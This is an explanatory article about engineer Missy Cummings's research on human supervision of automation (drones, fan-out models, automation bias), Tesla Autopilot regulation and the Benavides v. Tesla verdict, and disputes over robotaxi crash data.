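# Missy Cummings on autonomous systems, self-driving cars and AI hype

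## From Navy cockpits to the study of human supervision, 1988 onwards

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer who studies how people work with automated machines, including aircraft, drones, cars and weapons. According to George Mason University's *Mary (Missy) Cummings*, she earned a mathematics degree at the US Naval Academy in 1988, served as a naval officer and pilot until 1999, and was one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots. She completed a doctorate in systems engineering at the University of Virginia in 2004. She then directed laboratories on people and automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Duke University, and began advising the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in 2021. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Missy Cummings Takes AI to New Heights at George Mason University* (2023) reported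 that she joined George Mason University in Virginia that year to direct its autonomy and robotics center.

Her research question came from flying two jets with different control systems. In the older A-4, the pilot's stick directly moved the ailerons and rudder, the hinged surfaces that turn the aircraft. In the F/A-18, a computer reads the stick's position and calculates how to move those surfaces, a system called fly-by-wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings described military accidents in which pilots were unsure whether they or the computer had control.

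Cummings recalls that in her three years on the F/A-18 one person died each month on average, which would be about 36 people, and she attributes all of those deaths to problems between human and machine. The interview gives no accident records to support the figure. She also credits her return to school to a graph of worldwide aircraft accidents, because it shows a bump in the 1980s and 1990s on a long downward slope. The graph counts only aircraft certified to carry six or more people, so it leaves out fighters like hers and cannot confirm her figure. She had given a similar account in a 2021 podcast with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, where she added that she also left because the other fighter pilots did not want her on the team.

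The change from the A-4 to the F/A-18 went further in drones. In a 2010 commentary for the Harvard National Security Journal, Cummings called the word "control" a misnomer for most drone work. In manual control, a person steers a vehicle directly, as a pilot does with stick and rudder. In human supervisory control, the person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in occasionally, relying more on judgment and experience than on hand skills. Cummings describes this person as "on the loop" rather than in it.

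She thought the US Air Force had been slow to accept the difference. The Army trained drone operators in about ten weeks and had them command the aircraft by pointing and clicking. The Air Force required two years of pilot training for what she called the exact same vehicles, and let its pilots fly them by joystick despite the delay on a long-distance link. Pilot error caused roughly half of accidents with the Predator, an armed Air Force drone, and the service eventually made automated take-offs and landings compulsory. Cummings gave no comparable accident rate for the Army, so we can't tell from her figures how many of the Air Force's accidents the Army's method would have prevented.

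### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

If a drone needs only occasional instructions, one person might look after several. Pentagon planners wanted this in the 2000s, when a single drone still took more than one person to run. In simulations, the number of aircraft one person could manage had ranged from one to 12, depending on how automated the aircraft were.

Researchers who worked with ground robots had already proposed a simple estimate called fan-out (FO), which uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back up.

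FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Take a drone that can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds the operator can help four other drones for 15 seconds each, and get back to the first just as it needs help again. The formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones.

This assumes an operator who notices every problem at once and never faces two together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption and looked at how long drones wait for people. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, a drone.) A drone waits while the operator works out a solution and sends it. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone, or wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, which engineers call a loss of situation awareness. The first kind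 of waiting already sits inside interaction time. The other two make up a new term, waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, each drone in the example takes up 30 seconds instead of 15, and the estimate falls from five drones to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

The revised formula also shows why better automation may help less than expected. Suppose a new autopilot doubles the neglect time to 120 seconds. If waiting stays at 15 seconds, one person can again handle five drones. But if the operator has less to do, stops paying attention and takes 45 seconds to notice a problem, one person can handle only 120/60 + 1 = 3 drones, the same as with the old autopilot.

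To get real values for these terms, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. Nine of the 12 had flown aircraft, though none had operated drones in service. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers gave three people each to four versions of the software:

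| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed times and targets in a table, with the next expected action |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a colored timeline |
| Active | Marked coming periods of heavy workload and recommended schedule changes |
| Superactive | Armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interactions and 35 for queues, and made up 72% of all waiting in the harder session. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder session's delays into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the superactive version, which gave the operator the least to do.

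The size of these drops is uncertain because each version had only three participants, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the numbers to other settings. They offer the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a given person can manage. Their timing of lost awareness also has a weakness, because they counted any period when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. An operator silently thinking the problem through would look the same as one who had missed it. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the experiment, since any waiting lowers the estimate.

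### Automation bias and fading attention

In the harder session, users of the active version, which gave advice, left drones in the queue longer than users of the superactive version did, and about as long as people who had only the table. Cummings and Mitchell attributed this to fixation. In idle moments, these operators kept trying to perfect the schedule by following the computer's recommendations, and they lost track of the drones. The recommendations were also not very good, because the algorithm solved one conflict at a time and sometimes created another.

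This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Cummings had argued in a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, that once a computer offers a solution, people tend to disregard contrary information or never look for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that cockpit interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

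Other supervisors fail because almost nothing happens. Cummings began studying boredom after watching military drone operators sit for hours looking for anything to do. Predator shifts could last 12 hours. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues reproduced these conditions with a four-hour simulation that needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants supervised four drones, sent them to search areas and labeled what the drones found as hostile or friendly. The researchers filmed the participants to see when they turned away from the screen.

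Participants in the simulation spent almost half the time distracted, reading, snacking and checking their phones, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. The simulation required human input 5% of the time, but most people made extra work for themselves and spent 11% of the time interacting with it.

The best performer was also the most attentive, and Cummings said she was the person "we'd like to clone". The runner-up finished only 1% behind her despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He looked back at regular intervals, often enough to help the automation when necessary. Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently, and suggested that employers might select for that ability. Top performers also tended to score high on conscientiousness in a personality survey, though Cummings wondered whether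 such people might hesitate to fire a weapon.

Checking a drone at intervals works when the drone can wait. A driver may not have that time, because a person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, even just by pressing a brake, as Cummings told the Carnegie Council. She told Physics Today that her team had measured people's brain activity during a four-hour driving simulation, and that it dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving themselves. She did not say how many people took part or how large the drop was. Lower brain activity also does not prove worse driving, because a familiar task takes less effort.

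Boyer, Cummings and colleagues found some evidence for a link with performance in *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*. They used near-infrared light to track blood flow in the brains of people who faced a sudden burst of work after a long period of boredom. Those least engaged when the work arrived showed a weaker blood-flow response and did worse on a missile-defense task. A car or control room might one day use such a signal to check whether its human supervisor is fit to take over. Duke University's *Boredom and Driverless Cars* describes Cummings's laboratory as exploring this use.

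### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

These experiments deal with how well people supervise machines. To explain why machines need supervisors, Cummings uses the skill-rule-knowledge-expertise framework, a scale of four kinds of reasoning. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the first three levels in the 1980s. Each level builds on the one below it and copes with more uncertainty, by which she means the gap between the world and the machine's estimate of it. In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings works through the levels using a drone as an example.

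*Skill* is the ability to keep the aircraft in balanced flight. An autopilot does this by using sensors and feedback loops to correct small errors continuously. A drone cannot operate without one.

*Rule-based reasoning* follows stored procedures, much like a checklist. The drone stays inside a set area and takes pictures. The environment starts to interfere at this level, since clouds may hide what the drone is supposed to photograph.

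An agent needs *knowledge-based reasoning* when no rule fits and it has to form its own plan. In 2023 a Russian jet flew very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the US Air Force lost the drone. The drone had no rule for such an encounter. Cummings writes that a machine with knowledge-based reasoning would have changed course, altitude or speed by itself.

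*Expertise* is for the most uncertain cases, which have no obvious answer. Her example is a plant in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified the plant as a baby milk factory, but the US said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Whoever chose the target had to weigh, under time pressure, what the plant had once made, whether the Iraqis could have converted it and why the sign was in English. People still dispute whether the target was legitimate.

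Cummings places today's drones on the first two levels, skills and rules. They handle both so reliably that companies as well as armed forces fly them routinely, but in her view none of them can handle knowledge or expertise, so people must supervise them remotely. She says much the same of self-driving cars. The framework sorts tasks but has no measured boundary between levels, so two engineers could disagree about whether a machine that handles a new situation has reasoned about it or merely applied a very large set of learned rules. Most of the paper's tests of language models used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they cannot show where the models of late 2026 belong.

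The scale suggests a division of labor that doesn't always favor people. Cummings is glad to have automation take over landing drones from Air Force pilots, because landing depends on skill and rules and the automation does it better. She wants people to make the judgments higher on the scale. She told the Carnegie Council that designers should stop trying to replace humans and instead build joint tasks in which humans and AI work as a team.

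Such a team is hard to design because the better the machine handles skills and rules, the longer its supervisor waits between problems, and the problems that do arrive are the hard ones. In the MQ-9 case, people were supervising, but time delays kept them from stepping in. To counter boredom, Cummings proposes giving supervisors meaningful work during quiet hours. She concedes that this is difficult in a car, where the designer may have to limit the damage from a driver's wandering attention rather than prevent it.

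## Driver assistance, Tesla and the regulator, 2016–2026

In the mid-2010s, ordinary drivers began to face the same problem as drone operators. Carmakers were selling cars that could steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watched, features known as driver assistance. The best-known system, Tesla's Autopilot, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but leaves the driver responsible. Companies were also testing cars meant to need no driver. On March 15, 2016, Cummings, then at Duke, told the US Senate's commerce committee that such cars were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment".

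In *Hands Off* (2016), her written testimony, Cummings called on NHTSA to lead a testing program for corner cases, the extreme conditions in which a car might have to operate. Her examples of weak points included heavy rain, outdated maps and a police officer's hand signals. She wanted companies to publish their test methods and data so that outside experts could check them before anyone certified a self-driving car. She also backed a California rule that required a person in the driver's seat. She did not ask for a ban, and said she supported research on the technology.

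Google had advertised 2 million miles of driving without an accident. Cummings replied that New York's taxis cover that distance in a day and a half. She cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The number follows from the US death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have this chance of covering 275 million miles without a death:

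e^(−1.09 × 2.75) ≈ 0.05

A clean record of that length would therefore be strong evidence that the cars were safer than that. Over 2 million miles, the same fleet would have a 98% chance of killing nobody, so Google's record provided almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

Weeks after the hearing, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings later wrote that neither her plea nor his death moved the government to act. Brown's crash fits only part of her testimony, which was mostly about cars that drive themselves, while his needed an attentive driver. But she had also warned the senators that people would climb into the back seat believing their cars were on "autopilot". In a 2014 article attached to the testimony, she and Jason Ryan argued that as long as a person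 shares control, the design must keep that person aware of what the automation is doing. One of their examples was a 2009 Northwest Airlines flight that overshot Minneapolis by about an hour because both pilots were absorbed in conversation while the autopilot flew.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, drew similar conclusions from Brown's death. It recommended that six carmakers prevent the use of such systems outside the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to detect an inattentive driver. Tesla did not respond, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a later Autopilot lawsuit.

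### Self-certification

Tesla did not need anyone's approval to put Autopilot on the road. The United States regulates cars in five steps:

1. NHTSA writes safety standards for things like brakes, lights and airbags.
2. The carmaker declares that its own car meets them, which is called self-certification.
3. The carmaker starts selling the car, with no government approval.
4. NHTSA buys and tests some models, and collects complaints and crash reports.
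5. If NHTSA finds a violation or a safety defect, the carmaker recalls the car, voluntarily or under orders.

When Tesla introduced Autopilot, no federal standard covered how well a car must steer itself or monitor its driver. Tesla therefore did not have to certify either function, and NHTSA could act only after customers were using the system.

In aviation, a manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new airliner design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. Cummings pointed out that nobody would let an airliner land itself without test evidence approved by the FAA. She thought there was a strong case for requiring such evidence for cars, because their software relies on probabilities and has to handle so many different situations that it will fail in ways nobody predicted. In IEEE Spectrum, she proposed that agencies set operating limits for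 vehicles that use AI and issue permits based on those limits.

There are also arguments for self-certification. It gets useful features to drivers quickly, and if automatic braking saves lives, delaying it for approval means more deaths. Approval also requires officials who can judge the results of an agreed test, and no such test existed for automated driving in 2016. Cummings herself told the Senate that the government lacked such people, and she doubted whether NHTSA or any other agency could provide the leadership she wanted. Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the review to Boeing employees, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

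NHTSA eventually concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive while doing enough of the driving to make them overconfident, and that its name was misleading. Tesla agreed to a recall in 2023, seven years after Brown's death. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that even then, Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of roads it was designed for. NHTSA later counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation.

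### Tests and crash data

Cummings did some of the missing testing herself. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), Bauchwitz and Cummings examined Tesla's system at Duke with a grant from the US Department of Transportation. Cummings also co-wrote a 2022 journal paper on differences in how such systems alert their drivers. According to a summary on an owners' forum, Dan D.'s *Missy Cummings investigates Tesla (Aug 2022 IEEE)*, the paper compared three Model 3 cars, mainly on driver monitoring, and they performed differently.

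Such differences matter because drivers learn from experience when their car will warn them, and that experience misleads them if another car of the same model warns later or not at all. A regulator who tests one car also can't assume that the next will behave the same way. Three cars are enough to show that differences exist, but not how large they are across all the cars Tesla has sold, and software updates may have changed them since.

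In a later test of whether cars detect pedestrians, Cummings's team drove several recent models hands-free toward an inflatable dummy on a test track at 40 miles per hour, and repeated the test a couple of hundred times. She told Physics Today that one driver-assistance system currently sold cannot reliably detect a pedestrian. At that speed, a driver who trusts the system and looks away for two seconds travels about 36 meters. Cummings did not name the system or say how often it failed, so it can't be compared with other systems or with human drivers.

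Cummings calls automatic braking and blind-spot warnings must-haves. They stay in the background while the person drives, and act or sound an alarm when something goes wrong. She objects to convenience features that control the car's speed, pass other cars or take exits, because they turn the driver into a supervisor, and her earlier experiments had shown how a supervisor's attention fades. The same camera can help with both emergency braking and steering, so the distinction is about who does the routine driving rather than which parts the car uses.

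Cummings has also argued from crash data that people in cars using driver assistance were more often speeding, and more badly hurt, than people in other crashes. The features could encourage people to drive fast and pay less attention. But the pattern could also arise because drivers use assistance mostly on highways, where speeds are higher and a crash does more damage. And nobody can calculate the risk without knowing how many miles people drove with the features on, because a system with worse crashes could still save lives if it had few enough of them.

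Tesla used its mileage data in a Vehicle Safety Report that presented its cars as far safer with Autopilot than without. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that about half a million people would have been saved if every car had Autopilot. Mendel Singer, a statistician at Case Western Reserve University, criticized the report as an expert witness in 2025. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) published excerpts of the testimony. The excerpts came from an unnamed sender and mostly favor Tesla's opponents.

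According to Singer, Tesla counted a crash of its own cars only if an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner had gone off, but for other cars it used police reports, which include many milder crashes. He agreed that if a Tesla on Autopilot hit a toddler without setting off either device, the company would not count it as a crash. The comparison group also included buses and heavy trucks, and Tesla had corrected four years of wrong data without explaining the error. Singer knew of no independent study that had checked the raw numbers. These problems make Tesla's comparison a poor reason to believe Autopilot is safe, though they don't prove it is dangerous. A fair test would compare assisted and unassisted driving on the same kinds of roads, with one definition of a crash.

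### Inside the regulator

In October 2021, NHTSA named Cummings a senior safety adviser on a temporary assignment. Musk accused her of extreme bias against Tesla, and some Tesla fans signed a petition opposing her, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that she took the job despite threats to her physical safety. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg defended the appointment. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought the attacks were a calculated attempt to distract from the safety problems.

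It was reasonable to ask whether Cummings had a conflict of interest. She had publicly criticized Tesla, and since 2018 she had been a director of Veoneer, which supplied driver-assistance technology to carmakers. She left the board and sold her shares before starting at NHTSA. This removed the financial conflict but not the concern about her views, and in January 2022 the agency reportedly required her to stay out of all matters involving Tesla. NHTSA therefore lost her advice on a company whose cars she had tested, while it was investigating Autopilot. She left around January 2023, before the recall, so she probably had little part in it.

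The charge of bias is hard to settle from her statements alone, but her criticism of Tesla's driver monitoring, at least, doesn't depend on her being neutral. The NTSB had called the monitoring ineffective years before she joined NHTSA, and NHTSA reached its own critical findings while she was barred from the matter or after she had left.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Cummings returned to the subject in a court case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a rural road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

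Autopilot had cut McGee off for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla and hired Cummings as an expert witness. She gave four opinions about defects, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out along with Tesla's objections:

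| Alleged defect | Part of her evidence | Tesla's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | General Motors restricted its system to suitable highways | No industry standard required this, and GM's system was hands-free |
| The car judged attention by force on the steering wheel | The NTSB had called this a poor measure, and other carmakers used cameras that watch the driver's face | The car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel in the last 20 seconds |
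| The car detected obstacles but did not warn or brake | The car's video showed that it had detected a stop sign 61 meters ahead, a pedestrian and a vehicle | She could not say how Tesla should have designed the system |
| Tesla did not train or warn drivers well enough | McGee had no training, and 47 of 675 drivers in a Tesla survey thought the car could drive itself | No evidence showed that McGee was confused about what Autopilot could do |

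Tesla's objection about McGee's hands supports her point. He had a hand on the wheel while he looked for his phone, so a sensor in the wheel could not detect that he had stopped driving. The third opinion concerns how much time he had to brake. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 61 meters in about 2.2 seconds, so a warning at that distance from the stop sign would have given McGee half a second to react and about 1.7 seconds to brake. If he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds.

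Cummings's weakest point was the claim that Autopilot caused McGee's inattention. She conceded that he might have been distracted without it, and that she had no scientific study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. McGee's testimony supported both sides. He said he knew that driving safely was his job, but also that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear all four opinions, though she barred some remarks from Cummings's deposition as inflammatory. At this stage a judge decides whether an expert is qualified, uses reliable methods and can help the jury, not whether the expert is right. The other side can attack weak points in cross-examination.

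At the trial in July 2025, Cummings told jurors that Autopilot was "defective", according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025). Asked why Tesla had not restricted it to suitable roads, she said she believed the company was using the lack of restrictions to sell more cars, Transport Topics reported. Her engineering evidence could not establish that motive. Tesla blamed McGee alone, a defense it had used to win two earlier trials in California.

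In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. This was the first verdict by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, and Judge Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed, and four business groups argued for reversal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They said that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and that punishing Tesla would discourage companies from adding safety technology. But GM was already limiting its system to certain roads in 2019, and one of Tesla's own experts admitted that Tesla could have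 done the same. The groups' argument about braking is stronger. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake more often when there is no hazard, and Cummings herself has criticized such phantom braking.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. If the court does neither, they want punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

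## Five lessons from robotaxis and the dispute over crash data, 2023–2026

A robotaxi has no driver inside, so its operator can't blame a crash on a driver who looked away. By 2023 two companies were running robotaxis in San Francisco: Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. That July, about six months after leaving NHTSA, Cummings published an essay in IEEE Spectrum that drew five lessons from the failures of self-driving cars.

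### Errors move from drivers to programmers

Cummings objected that people misread a NHTSA figure when they say drivers cause 94% of crashes. Supporters of self-driving cars often make this claim to argue that replacing drivers would prevent most crashes. NHTSA had called the driver's error the last event in a chain leading to the crash, and had warned readers not to treat it as the cause. Poor lighting or a badly designed road may come earlier in the chain.

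She also argued that driverless cars still suffer from human error, because people make mistakes when they write the software. Her examples include a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in 2022. Such mistakes are hard to find because they have no effect until a vehicle encounters the situation that triggers them.

Waymo's later trouble with school buses fits the lesson well. Its cars kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in all its cars in December 2025. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) covers the episode. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues for optimism because a person who passes a school bus may or may not learn from it, while one properly tested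 update can correct thousands of cars. Shared software also spreads mistakes, however, and to judge whether the trade is a good one, we need to know how often the cars crash, which a list of failures doesn't show.

### Which human drivers?

In *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2024 conference paper, Cummings concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, responded to a preprint of her paper in 2023. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, they argued that she had compared two different kinds of crash.

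From 2021, NHTSA required companies to report any self-driving crash that damaged property, however slightly. Cummings compared these reports with national figures for police-reported crashes. People leave about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes unreported, so her comparison counted minor robotaxi scrapes of a kind usually missing from the figures for human drivers. In about half of Waymo's crashes, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Her data also mixed driverless cars with cars that had a test driver on board.

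Her paper gave Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco a rate of 16.5 crashes per million miles. The result of the comparison depends almost entirely on which human figure stands next to it:

| Human drivers in the comparison | Their crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US, police-reported crashes | 4.1 | 4 times as high |
| San Francisco, police-reported crashes | 5.9 | 2.8 times as high |
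| San Francisco, with an estimate of unreported crashes added | 10.5 | 1.6 times as high |
| San Francisco ride-hailing drivers, from company reports | 15.5 | About the same |
| San Francisco drivers, mostly ride-hailing, recorded by equipment in the car | 64.9 | A quarter as high |

None of these is a perfect match. The last one includes curb strikes that damaged nothing, which makes Waymo look better by comparison. The company reports come from Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which warns that ride-hailing drivers may not report every crash. These drivers are also younger, more often male and on the road for longer hours than other drivers, which puts them at higher risk. Much of Cummings's factor of four comes from the mismatch in reporting, and data on minor crashes can't show who drives better.

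Comparisons of more serious crashes are fairer because people report a larger share of them. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars, over 7.14 million driverless miles, had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The injury result was based on only three Waymo crashes.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, later did their own count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 977 incidents that self-driving companies had reported between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that were not crashes, took place off public roads or happened while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the remaining incidents to the police.

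Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. In San Francisco, it was only 35% lower. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall. For seven of the 64 crashes, the reports did not show whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 72% lower.

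Some of this advantage has little to do with driving skill. Almost half of the Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. The researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can do the same calculation for them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats per-mile comparisons as stronger evidence than raw crash counts, but only where the roads, places and operating conditions match.

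Waymo's latest figure is close to the independent one. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported the company's finding of 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. That is close to the 275-million-mile benchmark for deaths that Cummings cited to the Senate in 2016. Deaths are still a weak measure, though. The US average in recent years has been roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives:

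270 million × 1.1 / 100 million ≈ 3 deaths

As before, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 5% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of at most one, so a single death could change the conclusion. Injury crashes are much more common. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues measured, 1.49 per million miles, people would have had about 400. A reduction of 82% would leave about 70, and ten more or fewer would hardly change the result. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries, but little evidence about deaths.

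### Failures are hard to predict

A self-driving car interprets a scene with software trained on labeled images of things like cars, pedestrians and trees. Cummings's second lesson was that engineers can't list in advance all the ways this software will fail, because nobody can label every possible scene. The same car may behave differently on the same stretch of road when the angle of the sun changes.

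Her main example was phantom braking, which the industry had not anticipated. NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in two models, and Cummings wrote that cars from many manufacturers have the problem. Researchers suspect shadows, low sun and partly hidden objects but have not agreed on a cause.

In her 2026 paper, Cummings sorted self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four types:

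| Type of crash | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A truck backs up to make a tight turn and hits a robotaxi that doesn't move out of its way |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car detects a cyclist but takes a path that the cyclist can't avoid |

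The 50% figure is doubtful. In her 2025 paper on weapons, Cummings put missed detections at about 10% and false detections at twice that, or about 20%. That paper and the 2026 paper cite the same 2024 analysis by Cummings and Bauchwitz. The 2026 paper also uses 50% as the share of crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind. If all of those crashes were counted as false detections, the category is too broad. A robotaxi may be braking for a real pedestrian or waiting at a red light when a distracted driver runs into it. Kusano and colleagues noted that in many of Waymo's crashes its car was parked or properly stopped. To confirm a false detection, an investigator would need sensor records showing that the car braked for nothing.

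Cummings also wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars seemed to have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the human rate. Later data suggest that Waymo's rate, at least, is lower than the human rate. In crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 times for human-driven cars. There were only 13 such crashes, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than the human rate, but it is very unlikely to be double.

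In the same data, these collisions made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. Those shares can mislead. Waymo's was higher because it had so few crashes of other kinds. However, the study left out light bumps that people wouldn't report, and phantom braking could be causing many of them.

### Estimates are not judgment

The third lesson was that a good estimate of what is likely to happen is different from judgment. Cummings argued that the software can't detect when it has too little information for its estimate to be useful.

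In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across traffic in San Francisco. Halfway through, it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the intersection, and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. It would have been safer to finish the turn or to wait before starting it.

On October 2, 2023, about two months after the essay, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over to the curb. According to Cummings, the software had predicted the collision at least seven seconds before it happened, yet the car sped up. Once the woman was under the car, where it had no sensors, the software no longer took her into account. Cummings thinks a human driver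 would probably not have moved the car.

The woman spent almost a year recovering in hospital. Cruise settled with her for roughly $10 million, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Programmers can prevent an exact repeat with a rule that the car must not move if someone may be underneath it. On Cummings's scale of reasoning, that would be a rule-level fix, and it would not help with the next unforeseen situation. Her criticism is compatible with Waymo's low crash rate because most driving is routine. Software can avoid many of the ordinary crashes that people cause by drinking or checking a phone, and still handle a strange situation badly.

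An average can also hide a weakness with particular road users. Cummings says self-driving cars have trouble planning around bicycles. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the data are consistent with anything from a rate 62% below the human one to a rate almost four times as high as the human one.

### Models need upkeep

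A model trained on last year's streets may become less accurate as streets change. Engineers call this model drift. Cummings illustrated the need for upkeep with a Cruise car that ran into the back of a San Francisco bus in March 2023. The bus was articulated, with two rigid halves joined by a flexible section. Cruise explained that its software had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, which measures distance with lasers, had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that data.

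The crash is a weak example of drift, because the model had left out articulated buses, which had been running in San Francisco for decades. Roadworks are a better example, and Cummings had listed construction zones among the things that models must keep up with. In one of the early Waymo crashes that Kusano and colleagues counted, a car entered a lane under construction and a front wheel dropped off the edge of the pavement.

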